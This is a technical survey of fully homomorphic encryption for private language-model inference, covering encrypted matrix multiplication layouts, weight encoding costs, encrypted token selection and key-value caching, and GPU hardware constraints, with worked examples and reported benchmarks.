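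The baby-step giant-step method reduces the number of rotations to about 2√d. In the example, the server rotates the vector by one place and uses the two copies, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1), for all four diagonals. To use them for the last two diagonals, it first shifts those diagonals by two places, to (0, 2, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3, 1). This shift takes no encrypted computation because the server can read the weights. Multiplying the shifted diagonals by the two copies gives (0, 4, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 12, 1), which add up to (6, 4, 12, 5). Rotating this sum by two places gives (12, 5, 6, 4), the sum of the last two products in the table. The server needs two rotations instead of three, and for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns it needs 126 instead of 4,095. The number of multiplications stays the same.

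### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

Attention multiplies encrypted queries by encrypted keys, and later encrypted softmax outputs by encrypted values. The product of two ciphertexts (c₀, c₁) and (d₀, d₁) has three parts, c₀d₀, c₀d₁ + c₁d₀ and c₁d₁. Converting these back to two parts, called relinearization, requires evaluation keys and takes longer than the multiplications themselves. Multiplying a ciphertext by plaintext weights doesn't need this step.

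If an encrypted matrix needs rearranging, the server also has to do that under encryption. Park and colleagues describe a standard method for multiplying two encrypted matrices that uses three levels: one to rearrange both matrices, one to rotate the columns of one of them, and one to multiply. If one matrix is readable, the server can rearrange it without encrypted computation. Park and colleagues also let the order of the numbers in the slots change from one multiplication to the next, so their version for a readable matrix needs only one level.

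Measurements by Fan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much slower it is to multiply two encrypted numbers than to multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted weight. With a 128-token prompt, the weight matrices of one Llama 3 8B layer require about 28 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the two attention products require 134 million. In the first layer, their system Themis spent 5.32 seconds on the weight matrices and 0.80 seconds on the attention products, so each multiplication in attention took about 31 times as long. Encrypting the weights would make the 28 billion multiplications the slower kind too.

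Attention also takes a larger share of the time as prompts get longer, because it computes a score for every pair of tokens. Park and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens encrypted, but a score is encrypted if either of its two tokens is. Attention took 1.51 of the 2.66 seconds they measured for one layer.

### Layouts that fit together

A packing that makes one operation fast can make the next one slow. Suppose a ciphertext holds two vectors, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the server needs to rotate each by one place. If they are packed end to end, rotating the ciphertext by one place gives (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1), which mixes the two vectors. The server needs two rotations and two multiplications by vectors of zeros and ones to rotate them separately. If they are interleaved as (1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6), a single rotation by two places gives (2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4), which is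 (2, 3, 1) and (5, 6, 4) interleaved.

*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a layout that never needs conversion. Each ciphertext holds one column of the input, meaning the same entry from every token's vector. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), the ciphertexts hold (1, 3) and (2, 4). To multiply by a weight column (5, 6), the server computes 5 × (1, 3) + 6 × (2, 4) = (17, 39), which gives the output for both tokens without any rotations.

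Multiplying queries by keys does need rotations, and it produces one diagonal of the score matrix per ciphertext. This layout suits softmax because slot *i* of every diagonal belongs to token *i*, so adding the ciphertexts gives each token's total without rotations. Multiplying the softmax outputs by the values then produces columns again, ready for the next weight matrix.

The drawback is that a column of a 128-token prompt has only 128 numbers, while a ciphertext has 32,768 slots. MOAI fills the slots by processing 256 prompts together. Zhang and colleagues count 9,648 rotations per prompt for all the matrix multiplications in BERT-base, compared with 22,224 for THOR, an earlier system by Moon and colleagues. The MOAI figure is the total for a full batch divided by 256, so a user with a single prompt would have to wait for the full batch's roughly 2.5 million rotations, over 100 times as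 many as THOR needs.

THOR fills its ciphertexts with data from one prompt. It interleaves matching diagonals from different attention heads and places several of these groups side by side in each ciphertext. This layout requires the server to transpose, copy and mask data between some of the steps.

Themis also works on one prompt at a time. It passes data between layers in a single layout, ordered by position in the token's vector, and switches to temporary layouts within a layer. Its attention layout lines up the queries, keys and values in advance, so the scores can go directly into softmax, and softmax's output can go directly into the multiplication by the values.

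| | THOR | MOAI | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | BERT-base | BERT-base, later extended to Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
| 128-token prompts needed to fill the slots | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| Rotations when multiplying by weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where the layout has to change | Before attention and after softmax | Nowhere | Before and after attention |

Guzelhan and colleagues avoid a different rearrangement by having their matrix multiplication also split the data into attention heads and merge it again, without extra computation. With this and their other changes, BERT-Tiny ran 1.4 times as fast as in earlier systems.

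### The cost of preparing the weights

Matrix multiplication takes a larger share of the running time as models grow. In MOAI, multiplying by the weight matrices takes 18% of the time in BERT-base, and bootstrapping takes 74%. In Llama-3-8B, tested on 8-token prompts, the weight matrices take 80% and bootstrapping takes 12%. When vectors are five times as long, there are about five times as many numbers to bootstrap but about 25 times as many weights.

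Unencrypted weights also need preparation. Before the server can multiply a ciphertext by a diagonal, it has to encode the diagonal. It puts the weights in slot order, computes the polynomial that has these values at the slots' points, and reduces the coefficients modulo each limb. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that encoding makes a 16-bit weight about 110 times larger with a 1,763-bit modulus. Encoding the weights in advance reduced the time for one of BERT's matrix multiplications from 354 to 270 seconds. But with 2,048 tokens, the encoded weights of BERT-Base take up more than 700 GB, partly because the packing stores some of them repeatedly.

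Fan and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted THOR's layout to Llama 3 8B. Each encoded diagonal worked only with a particular ciphertext and position, so one layer needed 425,984 of them. The layer's weights would fill only 6,656 if each appeared once, which means that the server encoded every weight about 64 times. Storing a single limb of each encoded diagonal would take 208 GiB for one layer. The server therefore encoded the weights during inference. This is how it spent its matrix multiplication time in one of the middle layers, with a 128-token prompt on one H100:

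| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Putting weights in slot order | 10.99 s |
| Encoding weights | 17.03 s |
| Encoding other readable values for attention | 0.85 s |
| Rotations | 6.22 s |
| Multiplications | 3.80 s |
| Merging results and rescaling | 5.21 s |
| Total | 44.10 s |

Preparing the weights took 63.5% of the time. Rotations, which the designers of earlier layouts had worked hardest to avoid, took 14%.

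Themis splits a 128-token prompt by token across 16 ciphertexts, so it can reuse each encoded diagonal of weights for several of them. Compared with encoding every diagonal afresh, this cuts the number of encodings to a sixteenth for the query, key, value, gate and up matrices, and to an eighth for the other two. In the first layer, preparation time fell from 30.33 to 1.07 seconds, and the total time for the weight matrices fell from 41.37 to 5.32 seconds.

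MOAI mostly avoids this problem because it multiplies a whole ciphertext by a single weight. A polynomial that has the same value in every slot is a constant, so encoding it takes almost no computation.

### Where the remaining time goes

Fan and colleagues also timed the complete middle layer under both layouts:

| Stage | THOR-style layout | Themis | Share of Themis's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, including SiLU | 27.24 s | 4.32 s | 39% |
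| Bootstrapping | 5.10 s | 2.30 s | 21% |
| Attention products and softmax | 11.70 s | 1.40 s | 13% |
| Changing layouts | 0.92 s | 1.27 s | 11% |
| Query, key and value matrices | 5.71 s | 1.09 s | 10% |
| RMSNorm | 0.22 s | 0.49 s | 4% |
| Matrix that mixes the attention heads | 5.42 s | 0.24 s | 2% |
| Other | 4.56 s | 0.01 s | 0% |
| Total | 60.87 s | 11.12 s | 100% |

The layer ran 5.5 times as fast, although changing layouts and RMSNorm both took longer. Some of the speedup comes from better GPU code, since each layout ran with its own code. The comparison also puts THOR at a disadvantage, because Moon and colleagues designed it for a much smaller model and for weights encoded in advance. If preparation time were excluded for both, Themis would still multiply by the weight matrices 2.6 times as fast. Both versions used the modulus that is too large for 128-bit security, so a version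 with that level of security would probably be slower.

Better encoding can't save much more, because preparing the weights now takes only about a second per layer. Most of the time in the feed-forward network goes to the encrypted arithmetic, which is faster when the ciphertexts have fewer limbs. For example, in MOAI's timings for Llama-3-8B, multiplying by the query matrix took 20.2 seconds with 17 levels left, while multiplying by another matrix of the same size took 1.3 seconds with 2 levels left.

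### Storing numbers in the coefficients

When multiplying by the weight matrices, the server can avoid slots by storing the numbers directly in the coefficients of the encrypted polynomials. *Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication and FHE Bootstrapping* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reduces the work to ordinary matrix multiplication.

The toy scheme with key 12 and arithmetic modulo 1,000 shows why. The ciphertext (264, 145) decrypts to 4, because 264 + 145 × 12 = 2,004. In the same way, (287, 310) decrypts to 7. To apply the weights 2 and 3, the server handles the two parts of the ciphertexts separately:

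- The first parts give 2 × 264 + 3 × 287 = 1,389, which reduces to 389.
- The second parts give 2 × 145 + 3 × 310 = 1,220, which reduces to 220.

The new ciphertext (389, 220) decrypts to 29, which is 2 × 4 + 3 × 7. With a whole matrix of weights, the server collects the first parts of the ciphertexts into one matrix and the second parts into another, then multiplies each by the weights. This requires no rotations or encoding into slots. Standard libraries known as BLAS, optimized over decades, do these multiplications very efficiently. On one processor thread, Bae and colleagues multiplied an unencrypted matrix by an encrypted one, both 256 × 256, in 0.31 seconds.

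The rest of the model still needs slots. Multiplying two polynomials mixes their coefficients, so the server can't apply SiLU or softmax to numbers stored this way. It has to convert them before and after each weight matrix. Park and colleagues do it as follows when they multiply a single token's vector by a weight matrix:

1. Reduce the ciphertext to level 4.
2. Move the numbers from the slots to the coefficients, which uses three levels.
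3. Split the ciphertext into smaller ones with a ring of degree 4,096.
4. Multiply by the weight matrix.
5. Put the small ciphertexts back together into one of degree 65,536.
6. Run the remaining steps of a bootstrap, which restore the levels and return the numbers to the slots.

Bootstrapping already moves numbers between slots and coefficients, so the conversion adds little work if the ciphertext needs a bootstrap at that point. Bae and colleagues combined matrix multiplication with a bootstrap that processes many ciphertexts together, and the combination had 41% higher throughput than existing bootstrapping alone. If no bootstrap is due, the conversion uses up levels that the model could have used. It also leaves the numbers in a different order, which designers have to allow for.

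For this reason, Park and colleagues encode data in coefficients when multiplying by the weight matrices but keep it in slots for most of attention, where long prompts produce so many ciphertexts that bootstrapping them all would take too long. They also store only one copy of each unencrypted matrix used in attention and compute the shifted versions as needed, because the full set would not fit in memory.

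No direct test compares coefficient encoding with Themis's layout, because the FHE library that Fan and colleagues used does not fully support the conversion. With 128 encrypted tokens, Park and colleagues' feed-forward network for Llama-3-8B took 0.92 seconds per layer on four RTX 4090s, or 3.7 seconds of GPU time. Themis took 4.32 seconds for the same number of tokens on an H100, a much more expensive GPU. The systems differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but coefficient encoding looks at least competitive.

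Park (2025), in *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, also reduced the product of two encrypted matrices to ordinary matrix multiplication, and multiplied two encrypted matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in 85.2 seconds on one processor thread. Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, describe another method, which requires one of the two matrices to be in a different encrypted format. That is awkward for attention, where both matrices come from earlier encrypted steps. It might matter less for encrypted weights, since the developer could choose their format when encrypting them. Cheon, Kang and Lee (2025), in *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts*, work on multiplying many pairs of encrypted matrices at once, as attention with many heads requires.

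A more radical option is to replace CKKS with a scheme designed for matrices. Gentry and Yongwoo Lee have proposed one that has matrix multiplication as a basic operation. In *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (2026), Crockett, Gentry and colleagues use that operation to move numbers between slots and coefficients during bootstrapping, so each step needs only a small, fixed number of conversions with evaluation keys.

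## Generating text one encrypted token at a time

The systems in the previous sections pass a prompt through the model once, which gives the scores for one new token. A 100-token answer takes 100 passes, and each pass after the first needs the token from the previous one. The server cannot see the scores or the token because both are encrypted. The systems in this section encrypt only the user's input and leave the weights readable to the server.

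### Who picks the next token

In the user-assisted procedure, the server sends the encrypted scores to the user after every pass. The user decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts its vector and sends it back. The user can use any rule to pick tokens and can stop when the model produces its end-of-text token, but has to stay online the whole time.

In the server-run procedure, the server picks the token under encryption, looks up its vector and starts the next pass. The user goes offline after sending the prompt and decrypts the whole answer at the end. The server cannot decrypt the end-of-text token, so the user has to fix the number of tokens in advance. If the user requests 500 tokens and the answer ends after 50, the server still runs the other 450 passes.

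Kanpak and Unat compared server-run and user-assisted generation for GPT-2 small. Without a cache, their server-run system took 1,086 seconds per token. They calculated that the user-assisted procedure would save 24 seconds per token, or 2.2%, but would keep the user online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens. In their faster version with a cache, 24 seconds would be about 4% of the time per token.

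The choice between the user-assisted and server-run procedures matters more if the weights are encrypted too. If the developer and the user hold separate keys, the developer has to help decrypt everything the user reads. Generating 16 tokens then takes 16 decryption requests to the developer in the user-assisted procedure and one in the server-run procedure. The user-assisted procedure also shows the user a score for every token in the vocabulary, which reveals more about the model than the chosen tokens do.

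### Finding the highest score

A knockout tournament can find the highest score, but with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens it takes 18 rounds, and every comparison requires a deep polynomial. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* presents CutMax, which avoids comparisons. In each round, the server subtracts the average from every score, divides by a constant times the standard deviation and adds 1. It then raises the results to a fixed power. Scores well above the average end up above 1 and grow, while those below it shrink. After the last round, the server divides each result by the sum of all the results.

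For the scores 5, 3 and 1, with a constant of 2 and a power of 7, two rounds are enough:

| Step | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: center and scale | 1.612 | 1.000 | 0.388 |
| Round 1: seventh power | 28.3 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Round 2: center and scale | 1.707 | 0.666 | 0.628 |
| Round 2: seventh power | 42.2 | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| Divide by the total | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

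The result is close to (1, 0, 0), a one-hot vector with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. Each round needs one inverse square root, which takes fewer levels than a comparison of the same accuracy.

The number of rounds hardly depends on the size of the vocabulary. With four rounds on one H100, CutMax took 3.4 seconds for the 32,768 tokens of Mistral-7B and 4.6 seconds for the 151,936 tokens of Qwen2.5. It found the right token for all 100 test prompts with each model. An earlier method, NEXUS, ran on four older Nvidia A100 GPUs and took 79 seconds for a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and 163 seconds for one of 128,256. But NEXUS processed 32 inputs in that time, or one every 2.5 and 5.1 seconds respectively, so CutMax mainly shortens the wait for a single answer.

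### Looking up a token without knowing which

The server looks up the chosen token's vector by multiplying the whole table by the one-hot vector. Suppose the three tokens in the example have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 8) and (−6, 2). The server computes 0.998 × (4, 0) + 0.001 × (0, 8) + 0.001 × (−6, 2) = (3.986, 0.010), which is close to (4, 0). It has to include every token because it can't see which one was chosen. In Llama-3-8B, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, so each lookup involves 525 million weights. These weights aren't encrypted, so the multiplications are faster than those between two encrypted numbers.

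This lookup could also remove an obstacle to encrypting every weight, which is that existing systems give the user the embedding table to prepare the prompt. The user could instead send an encrypted one-hot vector for each prompt token, and the server would do the lookup. For a 128-token prompt and Llama-3-8B's vocabulary, these vectors would take up about 500 ciphertexts.

Rho, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models*, proved that no encrypted procedure made of polynomials can always produce an exact one-hot vector. The lookup therefore mixes in the vectors of other tokens, and the error carries over into the next pass. They simulated this without encryption in Llama-2-7B, using a selection method whose errors fall on the chosen token's neighbours in the vocabulary list, which are usually unrelated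 to it. The neighbours of "connection", for example, are the German word "zurück" and "Active". One answer to "Please introduce yourself" began as text about a university in Moscow and ended up repeating "MS".

Rho and colleagues reorder the list so that neighbouring tokens have similar vectors. Finding such an order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of points. In Llama-2-7B, reordering raised the average cosine similarity between neighbours (1 means that two vectors point the same way) from 0.024 to 0.271, and they report that this prevents the collapse. Reordering would probably help CutMax less, because when the top two scores are nearly equal, CutMax's leftover weight goes mostly to the token with the second-highest score, wherever it is in the list.

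### Storing keys and values

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so ordinary software keeps them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Under encryption, the difficulty is packing this cache into ciphertexts, because one token's vector in Llama-3-8B fills only an eighth of a ciphertext and the cache has to grow with each token.

*Cachemir* fills the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies of the vector, so the server can multiply by eight diagonals of a weight matrix at once. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 4,096 and 375 for an earlier layout padded with zeros.

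The cache uses the same interleaved order. Suppose a ciphertext has eight slots and the first token's key is (1, 2, 3, 4), stored as (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0). If the next token's key is (5, 6, 7, 8), the server arranges it as (0, 5, 0, 6, 0, 7, 0, 8) and adds it, giving (1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8). In Llama-3-8B, each ciphertext holds the keys of eight tokens. The values use a different layout so that the attention result comes out in the order the next weight matrix needs. In this layout, 128 ciphertexts per layer hold the values of up to 1,024 tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the whole cache takes about 17 GB, about 32 times as much as the same numbers unencrypted at two bytes each.

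*Cachemir* reports 1.61 minutes per Llama-3-8B token on one A100, with a 64-token prompt and 512 tokens in total. This time is the sum of separately timed parts. On a CPU, one layer took 478 seconds, 49 times as fast as the estimate for MOAI's method and 67 times as fast as the estimate for THOR's. Neither of those methods has a cache, and adding a simple one accounts for a factor of 28 in the first speedup and 39 in the second.

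The GPU figure is in doubt. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.16 minutes per token for a reimplementation of Cachemir, five times the original figure. Both results are for 512 tokens on an A100, and both were calculated by adding up separately timed parts. Some researchers worked on both papers, and the two papers agree on about 4.25 hours per token on CPUs.

ROSETTA reduces the 8.16 minutes to 5.18 by computing some nonlinear functions in TFHE. Softmax takes the exponential of every score, which suits CKKS because it processes thousands of numbers at once. It then divides by the total of those exponentials, which requires only one inverse and suits TFHE. For 1,024 scores on an ordinary processor, softmax took 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone, 57.9 with both functions in TFHE, and 22.2 with the exponentials in CKKS and the inverse in TFHE. Yu and colleagues kept the inverse accurate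 over a wide range by splitting it into four segments with separate lookup tables. Their approximations raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by 1.6% on average over five datasets.

### Running the whole loop under encryption

Cachemir doesn't pick tokens, so its tests supplied them from outside. Lim and colleagues called private text generation an open challenge in 2026, because nobody had yet combined a cache, token selection and an encrypted lookup in one system. Kanpak and Unat's AR-HE, published that October, combines all three. It picks each token with CutMax, looks up that token's vector, uses a mask to clear all but the new token's position, and adds the result to the encrypted text so far.

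The table shows how their optimizations add up for one generated GPT-2 small token on one H100, with 33 tokens of context:

| Version | Bootstraps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No optimizations | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Skipping work that cannot affect the answer | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
| Also packing sparsely filled ciphertexts together | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
| Also using an encrypted cache | 1,072 | 544 s |

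Before generating the first of these tokens, the server has to process the prompt, which took 4,630 seconds. Including this step, a 16-token answer would take about 3.6 hours. In runs without the cache, skipping and packing cut the prompt step by about 81%, to roughly 900 seconds, so the 4,630 seconds apparently do not include them, and the wait for the first token could probably be much shorter. Spreading the bootstraps over two or four GPUs helped less, saving 11 to 13% per token on a smaller model.

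Kanpak and Unat also derived a formula for the number of bootstraps. Without the cache, attention needs eight bootstraps per layer for every combination of a token position and a ciphertext: one before the exponential, six during softmax's repeated normalization and one before multiplying by the values. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and 33 positions fill three ciphertexts. With the cache, the attention term is no longer multiplied by the number of positions, and the rest of each layer processes only the new token.

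| Part of the step | No optimizations | With the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8 × 12 × 3 × 33 = 9,504 | 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 |
| Rest of the layers | 2,193 | 732 |
| Final steps, including token selection | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 11,751 | 1,072 |

For Llama-3-8B at the same context length, the formula gives 93,085 bootstraps without optimizations and 4,260 with the cache. At 368.4 milliseconds each, these take 9.53 and 0.44 hours per token. Kanpak and Unat did not run this model, which needs more memory than one of their GPUs has. The projection counts only bootstrapping time. For GPT-2 small, the same calculation gives 395 seconds, 27% less than the measured 544. The gap is probably wider for Llama-3-8B, because weight matrices take a larger share of the time in bigger models.

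### Where the encrypted choices went wrong

Kanpak and Unat compared each token generated under encryption with the output of the same model run without encryption. Most of these tests used nanoGPT, a small model that generates text one character at a time. They generated two tokens from prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens. All the tokens matched except at length 48, where the first was wrong. In longer runs on three other prompts, 24 of 24, 16 of 16 and 5 of 8 tokens matched. The prompt with 24 matches had tied for best in a screening of 20 prompts. Short runs of GPT-2 small also matched.

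Some errors occur when the two highest scores are nearly equal and the server picks the runner-up. That token may be a good choice, but all the text after it can change. The cosine similarity between the server's final vector and the unencrypted one is a poor guide to whether the token is right. One step produced the right token at a similarity of only 0.754, and another produced a wrong token at 0.9997.

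The parameters section describes the other cause, a bootstrap error about as large as the server's divisor. In the first layer, the divisor shrinks as the context grows, and in Kanpak and Unat's development settings it would shrink to the size of the error at around 45 tokens. Scaling the divisor up makes other numbers too large for the division method to converge. Prompts of 49 to 52 tokens still worked, so this isn't a sharp limit, but contexts of thousands of tokens would need more precise bootstraps or a different softmax.

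All these runs used random weights, which are enough to measure speed and check the arithmetic. But trained models have outliers that random weights may not reproduce, so it is unknown how often AR-HE would pick the wrong token in a trained model.

### Random choices, long contexts and conversations

AR-HE always picks the token with the highest score, whereas most chatbots choose at random according to the probabilities. Random choice adds very little computation. For each candidate token, the server draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln u) to the encrypted score. It then runs CutMax on the results, and each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. The server has the random numbers but can't read the scores, so the choice stays hidden. Anyone who reruns the computation to check the server needs the same random numbers.

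Many services use nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens by choosing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* imitates this by adding random numbers between 0 and 1 to the tokens' scores, and none of the test draws fell outside the set. But a token can be chosen only if its original score is within 1 of the highest. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, ordinary nucleus sampling at 90% could choose any of the three tokens, while this method would always choose the first. Lim and colleagues describe their own sampler, Hyperion, as much faster than encrypted argmax, which finds the token with the highest score.

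Long contexts are harder for AR-HE because each of its ciphertexts holds only four positions in Llama-3-8B, and every additional ciphertext adds 256 bootstraps per generated token. At 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 133,000 bootstraps, or 13.6 hours, per token. Cachemir packs the scores for 1,024 tokens into one ciphertext, so its time grows slowly. Yu and colleagues measured 8.16 minutes at 512 tokens and 9.77 minutes at 8,192. Using Cachemir's packing in AR-HE's loop would be an obvious next step, and CutMax would add only about five seconds per token.

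Memory and precision would still be problems. At 8,192 tokens, Cachemir's cache would take about 136 GB, more than an A100's 80 GB. Yu and colleagues tested the repeated-doubling method for softmax on scores between −128 and 128. From 512 to 8,192 tokens, its precision fell from 17 bits to 4, while the precision of ROSETTA's version rose from 12 bits to 18.

In a conversation, the server could keep the encrypted cache between turns and process only the new question. But the user normally reads an answer before asking the next question, so the new prompt depends on a decrypted result and possibly on its CKKS error. Kanpak and Unat's security proof does not cover such prompts, or prompts that a user resends after a bad answer. Rounding the result to a token does not solve the problem, because a small error can change the token when two scores are nearly equal. Adding noise to the decrypted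 output would solve it, but requires a proven limit on the error in the final ciphertext, which Kanpak and Unat have not established for AR-HE.

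## Choosing hardware: GPUs and special-purpose chips

FHE can run on any computer, because its security does not depend on trusting the hardware. The fastest published systems use GPUs, and several companies are developing chips just for FHE. All the language-model systems below run inference on encrypted inputs but let the server read the weights.

### What the hardware has to compute

Most of the work is multiplying polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Multiplying every coefficient of one polynomial by every coefficient of another would take 4.3 billion multiplications per limb. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) avoids this by replacing the coefficients with the polynomial's values at fixed points, so the hardware can multiply two polynomials by multiplying their values at each point.

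A small example uses polynomials with two coefficients, arithmetic modulo 17 and the rule that x² = −1. (CKKS has a similar rule for a much higher power of x.) The fixed points are 4 and 13, because their squares both equal 16 modulo 17, which is the same as −1.

| | Polynomial | Value at 4 | Value at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 + 2x | 9 | 10 |
| Second | 3 + x | 7 | 16 |
| Product | 1 + 7x | 12 | 7 |

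The values in the last row are 9 × 7 = 63, which is 12 modulo 17, and 10 × 16 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17. The inverse transform converts them back into the polynomial 1 + 7x. In a ring of degree 65,536, one transform takes 16 rounds of 32,768 multiplications, or about half a million in total.

NTTs account for more than half of the computation in CKKS, according to *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The hardware also has to convert numbers from one set of limbs to another, rearrange coefficients for rotations and multiply by evaluation keys. Limbs let it do all this with ordinary integers instead of 1,700-bit numbers. Cerium uses 28-bit limbs, which fit a GPU's 32-bit integer units. According to *Cerium*, the evaluation keys for a typical machine-learning program take up 10 to 50 GB. A single key can reach 60 MiB in *WHET*'s settings.

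### Why memory often limits the speed

A processor can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory delivers the numbers. Honghui You, Haoping Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, list the integer speed and memory bandwidth of five GPUs. Dividing one by the other gives the number of operations a GPU can do in the time it takes to read one byte:

| GPU | Trillion 32-bit integer operations per second | Memory bandwidth, TB per second | Operations per byte |
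|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 2.04 | 10 |
| H100 | 33.5 | 3.35 | 10 |
| RTX 4090 | 41.3 | 1.01 | 41 |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 1.79 | 59 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 120.0 | 1.60 | 75 |

To multiply by an evaluation key, the server reads each four-byte number of the key, multiplies it by another number, and adds the product to a running total. If this takes about ten integer operations, the server does only 2.5 operations per byte. The arithmetic units would then spend most of their time waiting for data, so an A100 or H100 would use about a quarter of its integer speed, and an RTX PRO 6000 about 3%.

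An NTT performs more operations on each number. If a round takes about seven operations per number, 16 rounds take 112. Reading the number once and writing it back once moves eight bytes, so the NTT does about 14 operations per byte. That is enough to keep an H100 busy but not an RTX 5090. If the GPU had to write the numbers to its main memory after every round, this would drop below one operation per byte. FHE hardware therefore benefits greatly from on-chip memory, where numbers can stay between steps.

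The measurements mostly fit this estimate. TurboFHE ran BERT-Base in 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 17.8 seconds on one RTX 5090, although the RTX 5090 has three times the integer speed. Most of the difference came from multiplications by evaluation keys and encoded weights, which ran 1.43 times as fast on the H100. But bandwidth isn't always the limit. On Llama-3-8B, an RTX PRO 6000 took 85.3 seconds and an H100 took 94.5, even though the H100 has twice the bandwidth. A beneficiary without data-centre GPUs could therefore get competitive speeds from workstation cards.

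Bandwidth is far lower for data from outside the GPU. An H100 can read a 60 MiB key from its own memory in about 0.02 milliseconds, but loading it over a PCIe 5.0 link, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer, would take about 1 millisecond. The keys therefore need to stay in the GPU's memory, and a large set would not fit in the 32 GB of an RTX 5090.

### Why AI chips are a poor fit

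AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers, often 16 bits or fewer. FHE needs exact products of much larger numbers. A 28-bit number can be split into four 7-bit pieces, but multiplying two such numbers takes 16 small multiplications, and the chip must then add the results and reduce them modulo the limb.

Floating-point formats also introduce rounding errors. The common 16-bit format, FP16, stores 2,049 as 2,048. That error would hardly affect a language model, but in an NTT the inverse transform would spread it over all the coefficients and ruin the ciphertext.

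The low-precision units are still somewhat useful. Converting between sets of limbs is a matrix multiplication, and GPU libraries such as Neo and WarpDrive use these units despite the extra work of splitting numbers. CROSS accelerates basic FHE operations on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but *Cerium* notes that CROSS does not run complete applications.

### GPU libraries

de Castro, Polychroniadou and Escudero, in *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, extended the OpenFHE library to run on GPUs. One pass through GPT-2 became over 150 times as fast as their CPU baseline, and many important operations, including bootstrapping, became about 200 times as fast.

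Such speedups depend heavily on the baseline. Cerium on a B200 bootstraps about 620 times as fast as one processor core but only 75 times as fast as 32 cores, based on the times in the parameters section.

Later libraries compete with each other rather than with CPUs, and much of their progress comes from combining steps. A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, small programs launched one after another. In Cheddar, a library with hand-optimized kernels, one bootstrap takes 1,490 kernels, more than half of which finish in under 10 microseconds. Each launch takes time, and kernels pass their results to each other through the GPU's main memory. With Cerium's compiler, which merges kernels automatically, a bootstrap takes only 472. Merging made bootstrapping 22% faster. On an A100, one bootstrap takes 34.2 milliseconds in Cerium, 40 in Cheddar and 31.8 in TurboFHE.

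For larger models, Cerium helps mainly by reducing memory use. Encoded in the usual way, the weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 TB. Much of this is redundant, because packing often repeats the same weights across a ciphertext's slots, for example as (3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5). If the pattern's length is a power of two, the encoded polynomial's NTT values also repeat, in runs of equal numbers. Cerium stores each distinct number once, which reduces the 112 TB to 982 GB. BERT-Base shrinks from 1.5 TB to 16.6 GB, small enough for a single GPU.

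The 982 GB still exceed the memory of most GPU servers, so Cerium keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and loads each layer's weights while the previous layer is running. This and similar measures cut the time for Llama-3-8B to 275 seconds, from 3,334 seconds when the GPU's driver fetches data on demand.

This compression would not work for encrypted weights, because a ciphertext looks random even if the numbers inside it repeat. Eight billion encrypted weights need at least 512 GB, which would take about a second to load over eight PCIe 5.0 links running at full speed. A server that could not keep the weights in GPU memory would have to reload them for every generated token.

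### Splitting the work across several GPUs

The simplest way to divide a ciphertext among GPUs is by limb. With two GPUs and six limbs, one GPU could hold limbs 1, 3 and 5 and the other limbs 2, 4 and 6. Additions, multiplications and NTTs handle each limb separately, so the GPUs can work independently. But every rotation and multiplication of two ciphertexts also needs a conversion with evaluation keys. This conversion combines all the limbs, so the GPUs have to exchange data.

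Communication between GPUs can take longer than the computing time saved by splitting the work. Gong and colleagues multiplied encrypted 512 × 512 matrices on RTX A6000 GPUs, splitting the ciphertexts by limb. The multiplication took 16.7 seconds on one GPU, 37.5 on two and 62.3 on four. With two GPUs, communication took 59% of the time.

The AEGIS system keeps limbs on the same GPU if the next conversion will combine them and, where possible, also keeps together the ciphertexts that belong to the same token. GPUs then communicate only when the model itself combines data from different places, as attention does. AEGIS also reorders rotations so that a GPU can send its first results while it computes the next ones. For 2,048 tokens, the system cut communication by up to 81% in attention and 58% in the feed-forward networks compared with earlier designs.

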